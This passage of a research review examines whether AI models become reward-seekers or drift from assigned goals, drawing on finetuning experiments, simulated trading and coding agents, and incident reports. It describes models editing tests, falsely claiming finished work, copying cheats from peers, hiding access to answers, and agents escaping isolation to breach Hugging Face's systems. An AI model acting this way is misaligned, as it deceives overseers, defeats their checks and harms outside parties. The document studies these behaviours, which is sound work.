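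The increase was clear on short Python tasks and the promise-breaking tasks. It was smaller on a set of ethical dilemmas and a set of longer programming exercises, and for some pairs of authorities the change was uncertain or slightly negative. The researchers don't know why. They had included the ten morally difficult sets because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading, but the weak result on the ethical dilemmas doesn't fit that expectation well. The models may have recalled the implanted beliefs less often during those tasks.

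### Models that had learned to cheat

The Countdown experiments did not establish whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes a reward-seeker. It might learn only a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without pursuing anything else the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues tested this with two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning to solve programming tasks. The reward depended only on whether the solution passed the tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files.

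The researchers implanted the same beliefs about programming style in each cheating model and its original version. Averaged over the three pairs that included the grader, the difference in the use of list comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, it was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version.

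The documents never mentioned editing tests, and choosing a for-loop doesn't involve editing them. The cheating training had apparently made the models more responsive to the grader's preferences in general. This makes the earlier results on cheating more worrying, because a model that has learned to exploit one loophole may also respond when it hears about another.

The difference between the two models matched Redwood Research's impression that gpt-oss-120b had become reward-seeking faster and more openly. However, Kimi's gap may have been smaller partly because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which had no natural authority over Kimi. On the promise-breaking tasks, where the researchers again scored only programming style, Kimi's gaps were small or negative and very uncertain.

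Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could measure the gap repeatedly during training. A sudden rise might show that the grader has started to reward something the model recognizes as unintended, perhaps before the cheating becomes common. They have not yet tested whether these measurements would work as a warning.

### Limits of the method

All the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one OpenAI model. The snapshots from that run had received no safety training. Such training might have weakened the grader's influence on the model, or only taught the model when to hide that influence. Most of the tasks were short and simple, whereas developers worry most about agents that work for days on research or software.

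Finetuning can also have side effects. Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents change only the intended beliefs, but they did not broadly compare the models before and after finetuning. Results from their own organisms give some reason for caution. Each organism acted for its trained authority in about 70% of held-out scenarios before finetuning on the documents, but in only 37–46% afterwards. The organisms still clearly favoured their trained authorities, but the finetuning used to measure this preference had also weakened it.

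The researchers usually finetuned a model only once for each setting. They repeated one setting five times, with a smaller model and an earlier version of the recipe, and the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so rates from independent sets would probably have varied more. Even so, the variation would have to be many times greater to explain a gap like the one between 87% and 9%.

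The choice of authorities also matters, because a model might give more weight to one the researchers left out, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. And if a future model could detect an implanted belief, it might suppress the behaviour that would reveal its preferences. The method would then fail for the same reason that stating the belief in the prompt does.

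### The attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3

vigji carried out the Olmo 3 experiment mentioned earlier during ARENA 9.0, an AI safety course, and reported it in December 2026. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the research institute's announcement of November 2025, outsiders can follow the whole development of the Olmo 3 models and trace them back to their training data. In the stage of reinforcement learning that separates vigji's two snapshots, the reward depends on automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct.

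As in the original study, vigji used synthetic documents to teach the models what the grader likes and what another authority likes. If reinforcement learning had made Olmo a reward-seeker, the later snapshot should have sided with the grader more than the earlier one, but it didn't.

This result could mean that Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or that the method failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their documents and recipe many times before the method worked reliably, had warned that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor set-up. Kimi's small gap is another reason for caution, since the model had demonstrably learned to rewrite its tests.

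Differences between Olmo's training and o3's could also matter. Before this reinforcement learning, Ai2 had trained Olmo to imitate good answers and then to prefer better answers to worse ones. This may have made Olmo's tendency to follow users' wishes strong enough that later rewards changed it little. The o3 run may also have used much more reinforcement learning.

Some evidence suggests that the amount of training matters, at least for a related trait. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differ only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of this reinforcement learning. The extra training roughly doubled how often the model said that it might be in an evaluation. But a model can notice that someone is testing it and still ignore what the grader rewards. Repeating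 vigji's experiment on Olmo 3.1 would show whether the extra weeks also made its behaviour depend more on the grader.

Testing a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please graders would help to separate the explanations. If the same documents produced a large gap in that version, that would show the method works on Olmo, and the null result would be good evidence that ordinary training had not made the original Olmo a reward-seeker. vigji published the code, documents and outputs, so other researchers can run this test without starting from scratch.

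Meinke writes that models now fairly consistently turn out to be reward-seeking, and cites an incident in which models broke rules to get a high score. The belief experiments alone don't support such a general claim, because they cover one training run in which reward-seeking grew and another in which a student project found no growth.

### A new goal or an existing dependence

The two copies of a snapshot start with the same weights, are trained on equal amounts of text about the same subjects, and get no reward for either behaviour. The only intended difference is which preference the documents attribute to which authority. If the copies then behave differently, the snapshot's behaviour most likely already depended on its beliefs about the grader, so the documents could change the behaviour by changing those beliefs, without changing the goal.

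An unintended effect of the finetuning could in principle produce the same result, but only if it favoured whatever the grader preferred, and did so more strongly in later snapshots. A general tendency towards honesty or list comprehensions would not fit that pattern.

The growth of the gap between snapshots, by contrast, came from retraining. Reinforcement learning changed o3's policy by making its behaviour depend more on the grader. Developers could easily overlook such a change, because a model can keep doing the same things for a different reason.

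Brittle alignment could therefore develop in two steps. First, training makes a model's good conduct depend on the grader. Later, the model learns something new about the grader and stops behaving well. Højmark and colleagues found evidence for the first step in o3, and showed that a belief can control whether the model keeps a promise. They did not follow a single well-behaved model through both steps, since the late snapshot was already breaking most of its promises.

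A positive gap also doesn't show why the model follows the grader. An agent that values reward for its own sake would follow it, and so would a schemer. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seekers. The two kinds of agent would behave alike while they thought a grader was scoring them, but the schemer would stop making ducks once it no longer needed the grader's approval.

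## Experiments in which goals drift without any retraining

A language model's behaviour can change as its context grows, even if nobody rewards it or finetunes it on documents about its grader. This is because each action depends on everything in the context: the model's instructions, other people's messages, tool outputs and the record of its own earlier actions.

### How examples in the context add up

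Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the examples in a context as evidence about how the model should behave. Suppose the choice is between acting as a paperclip maker and acting as a duck maker. Training sets the starting odds, and each example of duck-making in the context raises them. After N examples,

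ln(odds of ducks) = ln(starting odds) + kN^(1 − α)

where k is the strength of the evidence and α, a number between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less.

With starting odds of one to a thousand, k = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of making ducks is about 3% after 12 examples, 12% after 24, 50% after 48 and 95% after 96. Developers who tested the agent with a dozen examples would see almost no effect, but a few dozen more would greatly change its behaviour.

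Bigelow and colleagues tested this account mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They showed it up to 128 answers that a particular character, such as a narcissist, might give, and then asked whether it agreed with a new statement. The equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data the researchers had not used to fit it. The examples all supported the same character, whereas real contexts are less consistent. None of the examples offered a reward, so an abrupt change of behaviour in a long context is not in itself a sign that the agent has found a better reward.

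### Drift in a simulated trading fund

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents would keep an assigned goal when the people around them argued for a different one. Each agent managed a portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The researchers instructed it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and a budget, then bought and sold shares. They divided the shares into two groups, one for each goal, so the agent could not serve both at once.

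The agent faced four kinds of pressure. It read news that the fund was struggling or that competitors were doing well, emails from dissatisfied investors and employees, and distracting technical questions. Once it had strayed, it also read articles that praised its new strategy. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal.

The drift score measures how much worse an agent does in a run under pressure than in a run without it. If an agent puts 80% of its available budget into the right shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An agent that was bad at picking the right shares would do badly in both runs, so its score would stay low.

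Given a plain statement of the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. They drifted in both directions, so a built-in preference for green investments can't fully explain the drift. Drift nearly disappeared when the researchers added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

The emails caused the most drift when they appealed to values that developers train into models. One email arguing that the agent could help pension funds by pursuing profit caused more drift than messages that bluntly demanded the change. An agent swayed by such an email may be trying to work out what its employer really wants, which would also explain why a more emphatic instruction helped so much.

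Stronger wording was not enough to prevent drift in a second experiment. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund managed $5 billion, then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, but in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold. The other models also erred more by failing to sell old shares than by buying wrong ones.

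Arike and colleagues then tested whether the drift occurred because the instructions had become too distant. They replaced the profit-seeking period with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most drift scores were much lower, so distance alone explained little. Consistent with this, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that agents running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes broke down, but with no clear relation to how full their context windows were.

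In another test, the researchers replaced the agent's past replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do so again. Arike and colleagues take this as evidence that agents continue their own earlier patterns of behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random text can't place trades, and this counts as drift in the scoring. The test therefore shows that a long record can lead an agent away from its instructions, but not that the agent adopts the goal the record suggests.

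### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading experiment with newer models, using the more emphatic instructions. Only the older GPT-4o mini strayed from its goal under direct pressure. The researchers then gave GPT-4o mini's full record to each of the other models, as if it were that model's own, and had each one manage the fund for ten more quarters.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two models mentioned earlier that drifted further after such a takeover. In one transcript, Qwen described a renewable energy holding favorably as part of "our commitment to sustainability", though its instructions were still to ignore emissions. Models that reasoned at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. When the inherited record included a 32-quarter period spent on a temporary goal,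 only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

Much of the remaining drift came from agents that knew their goal. They spent each new budget on profitable shares but kept the low-emission shares they already held. In one case, Qwen stated that profit was now its sole objective and identified two holdings it ought to sell, but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. If the paperclip maker behaved like this, it would make paperclips with every new delivery of wire. It would also fail to act on its goal by leaving a duck machine running, because nobody had told it to turn the machine off rather than because it preferred ducks.

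Menon and colleagues tested how strong this inertia can be by letting each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewriting the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasoned first usually noticed the new instructions, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing the complete opposite of its mandate. The models that missed the change kept doing what their context showed them doing, without having found anything more rewarding. This supports the explanation that Arike and colleagues proposed.

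This inertia could protect a good goal as well as a bad one. An agent with a long record of making paperclips might be slow to switch to making ducks, even if someone asked it to. But the same agent could easily drift from its goal if it took over a colleague's work.

The results also suggest that a simple obedience test won't predict which agents will drift. When Menon and colleagues put one goal in the developer's instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message, Qwen mostly followed the developer, yet it was among the models that inherited drift most readily. The Gemini models usually followed the user, but they did better than Qwen in several of the drift tests.

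Drift in one task also doesn't reliably predict drift in another. In a simulated emergency room, the researchers told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, then used reports of deaths to pressure them to treat the sickest first. When models took over from an agent that had drifted under this pressure, all except Qwen largely returned to the instructed priority. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. Many people would prefer the agent that strayed from these instructions, so the direction of drift matters too.

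Watching each action might not catch drift early. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift develops through actions that look plausible individually, and a check at the end may find it only after the agent has done a lot of work.

### Learning from rewards inside one context

In the trading experiments, the agents earned no extra reward for drifting. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, came closer to the rubber-duck story by letting models see their reward and try again. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to claim it had finished research it had not done. After each failed attempt, the researchers showed the model its low reward and asked it to reflect on how to improve, keeping all earlier attempts in its context.

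GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts. When it made repeated attempts in one context, it edited the checklist in 2% of runs, and the highest rate for any model was 97%. The weights stayed fixed throughout. Testing only single attempts would therefore have missed behaviour that feedback produced within a few tries.

However, the researchers made honest work earn too little and explicitly asked the models to look for something better. Some models also seemed to be trying to help by finishing the checklist, although the instructions said it was too late. The experiment shows that a model with fixed weights can discover an alternative reward source, but not that it would abandon honest work that earned well to pursue one.

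Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied agents that keep a record of their rewards and use it to choose what to do next. They use the term "alignment tipping process" for a shift in which this experience comes to outweigh the agent's earlier training. Their procedure for a single agent is:

1. Start with an empty history, H₀.
2. In round r, give the model M a prompt Pᵣ that contains the task and the history so far, Hᵣ₋₁.
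3. Let the model choose an action, dᵣ.
4. Calculate its reward, Rᵣ.
5. Add the pair (dᵣ, Rᵣ) to the history and begin the next round.

The researchers applied this to mathematics problems that the agent could solve by running Python code or by reasoning alone. The agent lost 0.7 for using code and 0.2 for reasoning alone. It gained 1.2 for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Because it could solve the easy problems without code, it netted 1.0 on each by reasoning alone and only 0.5 by using code. After several rounds of easy problems, it faced a hard one.

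Before this, Han and colleagues had trained versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool. They trained one version with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and an extra 0.5 for using code. The following table gives its results on 157 hard problems. In round 0, it had seen no easy problems first.

| Round | Used the tool | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
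| 0 | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 17.2% | 45.2% |

By round 5 the trained model used the tool less often than the original model, which had gone from 45.2% to 24.8%. Its accuracy was also lower than the original's 50.3%. A version trained by DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one response to another, also lost about half its tool use. The smaller changes in accuracy mean little, because with 157 problems chance can easily move a result by four points. The fall in tool use is too large and steady to be due to chance.

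### Whether the agent made a sensible saving

Han and colleagues told the agent to maximize its reward and pick the strategy with the highest expected payoff, so an agent that skips code to save money might just be following instructions. Using code costs an extra 0.5. On a hard problem worth 5.0, it is worth using if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. If a correct answer earns only 1.2, code must raise the chance by more than about 42 points.

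The average profit on a hard problem can be calculated from the results in the table as the value of a correct answer times the accuracy, minus 0.7 for each use of the tool and 0.2 for each problem solved without it. At 5.0 per correct answer, drifting reduced the GRPO-trained model's profit from about 2.47 in round 0 to 1.97 in round 5. But in the sample prompt that Han and colleagues published, the agent is told only that correct answers earn 1.2, even though the question is hard. At 1.2, its profit would have risen slightly, from about 0.22 to 0.26.

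The agents didn't need a new goal to give up the tool. If they saw only the lower figure, they were reasonably trying to save resources based on incomplete information. If they knew about the 5.0, they had generalized badly from the easy problems.

Imitation could also explain the result, because a history in which reasoning without code was rewarded also gives the agent examples to copy. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the actions in the history the same and changing the rewards. If the history showed that reasoning alone earned no reward, an agent that learns from reward should return to using code, while an agent that copies its past actions would continue without it.

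Han and colleagues also ran a game with eight agents, each starting with one unit of capital and deciding in every round whether to collude. If at least t of them colluded, the colluders' capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B not to collude, then let the agents play three rounds in which each could see all the others' past choices.

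When the threshold for successful collusion was four agents (t = 4), GRPO training reduced the initial rate of collusion from 76.8% to 35.7%. In later rounds, collusion rose at thresholds of two and four and fell, often almost to zero, at six and eight. In one run with a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The size of the payoff usually mattered less than the likelihood of success. At a threshold of six, for example, collusion among untrained agents increased only with the highest payoff tested.

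The agents seem to have been responding to what had worked, but success and popularity are hard to separate in this game because collusion succeeds only when enough agents take part. A round in which seven agents colluded and fell short of a threshold of eight would help separate the two. Agents that copy the majority would collude again after such a round, while agents that learn from reward would be less likely to.

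"Collusion" is also a harsh name for the choice the agents faced. The prompt described it as investing in a shared public pool that would increase everyone's capital if it succeeded. Nothing in the prompt marked investing as wrong, and most people would probably call it cooperation. The game shows that experience can override a trained preference, but the agents could not have known of any moral reason to keep this one.

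A third experiment shows that the effect of such training can also last. Eight agents on two opposing sides negotiated over quantities such as a city's noise limit, and the researchers counted an agent as straying if its proposal failed to move the number in its own side's favour. Over six rounds, the original Qwen model and GPT-4.1 mini strayed more and more. A version of Qwen that the researchers had trained with DPO to keep to its role strayed little throughout.

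### The spread of cheating through a group

Agents that share their work can learn of a more rewarding option from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work in a round as one agent. The agents worked on programming problems with one wrong test that every correct solution failed. Their instructions forbade them to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit a correct solution that failed, or stop and report the problem.

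Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

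In that experiment the cheating rate was already 44% before any cheat appeared in the record, mainly, it seems, because of a sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. This experiment is the closest of these to the paperclip maker reading in a manual that ducks earn more, because the agents knew the rule, learned what the grader would accept, and often broke the rule.

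Vaid considered two explanations for the spread. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply show the agent how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. To compare these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same code with different labels. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat despite the penalty.

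Labeling cheats as rejected also did little to stop other agents from cheating. Vaid had another AI check each submission, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, almost always labeled as rejected, 59 cheated. A developer who catches a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may still teach them how to do it.

Some of the agents may also have thought that the test reflected what the user wanted. When the record included a statement that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in Luna. A wish to satisfy the user could therefore explain part of GPT-4.1's cheating but fits Luna's behaviour less well.

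Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat.

Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The proportion of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents planted in the network posted warnings, the final proportion was 12%.

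Other models responded very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. It evidently understood the problem, so a lack of skill can't explain why it didn't cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, often copied hacks from an agent that had learned them in training, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. Resistance seems to depend on the model and the kind of cheat, not just on the model's developer.

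Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much smaller average effect. They put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams with a scripted teammate. The share of agents that cheated was 62.9% when the teammate said nothing, 66.2% when it said it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did so, and 55.7% when it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why.

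Results varied widely around the average, and a teammate could influence only agents whose behavior was not already fixed. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did and submitted its work without reading the message. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent teammate, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45.0% with an honest one.

Differences in the instructions probably explain some of the gap between the two studies. Ozer and colleagues told every agent that the system would accept its work once all the tests passed, and they forbade changing the test file but not hard-coding the expected answer. Many agents therefore cheated without any encouragement. Their agents also received only a message from the teammate, whereas Vaid's could read working code for the same problem. Vaid's 94% measures how far cheating can spread when agents that would otherwise seldom cheat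 see a clear example, and is not a rate to expect in every team.

### What remains after the context is cleared

A model with fixed weights returns to its starting state if developers clear its context and restore its original instructions, so none of the effects in this section would persist in the model itself. They could persist in whatever the agent has changed outside its context, or in notes and records that the next agent reads.

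Vaid tested this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself. In the large networks, where no cheat was labelled as accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

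The drift that Arike and colleagues observed should likewise disappear in a new session, but the portfolio would still contain the wrong shares. A new agent would have to notice and sell them, which many of the agents failed to do. The models that inherited GPT-4o mini's record should recover their earlier resistance if developers remove the record. Giving them a summary of it might bring back some of the drift, depending on what the summary contained.

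Without its history, an agent like those Han and colleagues studied would go back to using its tool about 57% of the time. But developers build such agents to learn from experience, so they would have a reason to keep the history. To delete only the misleading parts, they would have to recognize that a series of correct answers to easy problems was misleading. Agents in a group could still learn the cheat from a shared code repository, even if each one's history were erased.

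Clearing the context can also do harm if it removes the agent's instructions along with its bad examples. *The Horizon Gap* warns that compressing a long context can silently erase material. A paperclip maker that kept its summary of how profitable ducks were but lost the instruction to make paperclips would be worse off than one that kept its whole history.

The change could become permanent if developers trained a model on what an agent did after drifting. McKee-Reid and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o mini on its successful attempts at several tasks it could game, including attempts that succeeded through reflection on its rewards. In two of three repeats, the resulting model occasionally edited its own reward function, even with no earlier attempts in its context. Models finetuned only on examples from single attempts never did so.

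## Observations of deployed and pre-release models

Early in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had trained a model with a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The trained model learned to mention them, and new models picked up the habit when OpenAI finetuned them on that model's answers.

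This harmless case closely resembles the rubber duck example in that retraining caused the shift. The developers had accidentally created an alternative reward source, and nothing suggests that any model had been hiding an interest in goblins. But an answer can mention a goblin and still be correct, so the models gave up little for the extra reward, whereas the paperclip maker has to stop making paperclips to make ducks.

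In most of the more serious incidents, it is less clear that an agent switched from honest work that still earned reward to something that earned more.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation reached the internet, then broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model, which ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

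Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they set up without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They recognized that attacking another company was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

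OpenAI attributes the incident to reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The evidence for persistence is strong. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents may also have spent longer on these tasks, which would have given them more time to find the board.

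Most of these agents probably had no legitimate way to earn the reward, so their behaviour can't show whether an agent that earns a steady reward from its intended task would abandon it for one that yields 30% more.

The agents continued the attack because they misunderstood how they would be scored. They had already obtained the correct answers by a forbidden route, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers. But a published description of the test convinced the agents that the scorer would also check how they got the answers, so many kept working on Hugging Face for no gain in score. Like the models in Højmark and colleagues' experiments, they acted on what they believed the grader rewarded.

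A wish to please the developers doesn't explain this behavior well, because the instructions allowed only one route to the answer and the agents were trying to disguise a different one. If the agents had known how the scorer worked, they would probably have submitted the answers and stopped. That would still have been cheating, so their mistaken belief about the scorer explains why they continued the attack better than why they cheated at all.

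At least one agent did change course during the incident. It was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorization to continue. Its behavior shifted with context and it had hidden nothing beforehand, but the trigger was permission from a peer, which also encouraged cheating in Vaid's experiments. The agent was already taking part in a forbidden collaboration when it paused, so the pause does not establish a long record of good conduct. Other agents read the board and refused to join, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

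OpenAI re-examined a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents searched for hidden files and grading code more often as the run went on. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced such behaviour and may have made the model more likely to cheat in the July tests. This resembles the shift that retraining produced in the cheating experiments, but measuring how much the reinforcement contributed would require a matching run without the loopholes.

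In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames agents' misbehavior on training with narrow numerical targets. He quotes one agent's justification for carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it". He also cites Anthropic, which attributed its own agents' security breaches to recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task.

Recklessness differs from brittle alignment because a reckless agent may break rules but still pursues its assigned goal. Most of the July agents kept trying to pass their test. According to OpenAI, however, some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. That is closer to goal drift, although these agents had also begun with tasks they got stuck on.

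### Concealed access to an answer

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic considers the model its best-aligned up to that time, but warns that its rare misaligned actions can be very concerning. Anthropic analysed instances in which the model covered up wrongdoing, including one where it hid its access to the correct answer to a task and another where it hid a way around its permissions.

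A paperclip maker would do something similar if it had to estimate how many clips were in a crate, found the packing list, and presented the listed number as its own estimate. The list is an alternative reward source, like the ducks. But unlike in the honest case, the agent's report doesn't match what it did, and a deception detector could detect the mismatch.

The cover-up doesn't show that the agent was dishonest before it saw the answer. Until then, it may have intended to work the answer out. One cover-up is also weak evidence of deceptive alignment.

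METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about what it did. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all of these cases. Such monitoring can catch a shift after it begins, but logs that show no problems can't rule out a later shift.

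### User reports from ordinary work

Most use of AI agents happens outside such tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. The project collected posts from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X, and used a language model to sort them into fourteen categories. The published figures exclude the posts from X, records from the AI Incident Database, and labels with confidence below 0.9.

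The classifier labelled 217 reports (6.0%) as reward hacking, 1,566 as overeagerness and 622 as destructive actions. A report can have several labels. It rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of reports and severe in 3.4%. The project describes its entries as reports, not verified events.

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents misbehave. The 217 reports would imply a rate of about 0.2% if they came from 100,000 sessions, but about 0.0002% if they came from 100 million. Nobody knows how many sessions there were, or how many users had the same problem and didn't post about it. People are also more likely to write about a deleted database than about a test that an agent quietly weakened. An increase in reports might only mean that more people were using agents.

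The count also depends heavily on the definition of reward hacking. The accompanying essay, also called *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, describes the collection as more than three thousand examples of reward hacking. It uses the term for overriding safeguards to finish a task and for work that only looks finished, and it attributes both to training that rewarded the wrong things. That explanation is plausible, but the reports don't test it. An agent that deletes a user's files may be pursuing what its grader rewarded during training, or it may have misunderstood which files it could delete.

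Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce that examined complete, real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened monitoring and review. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case. Because the sample included sessions in which nothing went wrong, it is better evidence of how often agents misbehave, but it still doesn't show whether an agent had changed.

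### Evidence missing from incident records

Suppose a user works with a coding agent for a month without problems, and then the agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes. The agent may have changed, or it may always have been disposed to rewrite tests it couldn't pass honestly and only now encountered one. Telling these explanations apart would require the saved-copy experiment described earlier.

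After the July breach, OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model, and their investigation did not cover how its behaviour arose in training. At first, most messages on the board were about valid solutions, but by 10 July most were about fooling the scorer. This shows a change in the group, but because new agents kept arriving, it doesn't establish that individual agents changed their aims.

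Incidents also lack a comparison in which the agent does the same work without the temptation of an unintended way to score. OpenAI later built a test for how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software, so context has a very large effect on behaviour. But this comparison changed the instructions and the software together and left the temptation in place. A better test of whether alignment is brittle would remove only that temptation and keep everything else the same.

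It is also hard to know what an agent believed. The records from July are unusually good because they include the agents' reasoning, which is how the investigators discovered the mistaken belief about the scorer. But there was far too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on other AI agents to analyse most of it, and these often adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying. In at least 7% of the records, agents had also faked some of their own tools' outputs. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed more convincing ones.

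METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that underlying "motives" would be a central question. For the paperclip maker, investigators would have to establish when it learned about the ducks, what it expected them to earn, and what it would have done without them.

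### Cheating rates in tests

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks before the model's release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answers.

METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

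| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, so the model must have cheated on every attempt at those tasks. A check on short tasks alone could have made the model look much more honest. But the long tasks may also have had more loopholes, so the result doesn't show that length itself caused the cheating.

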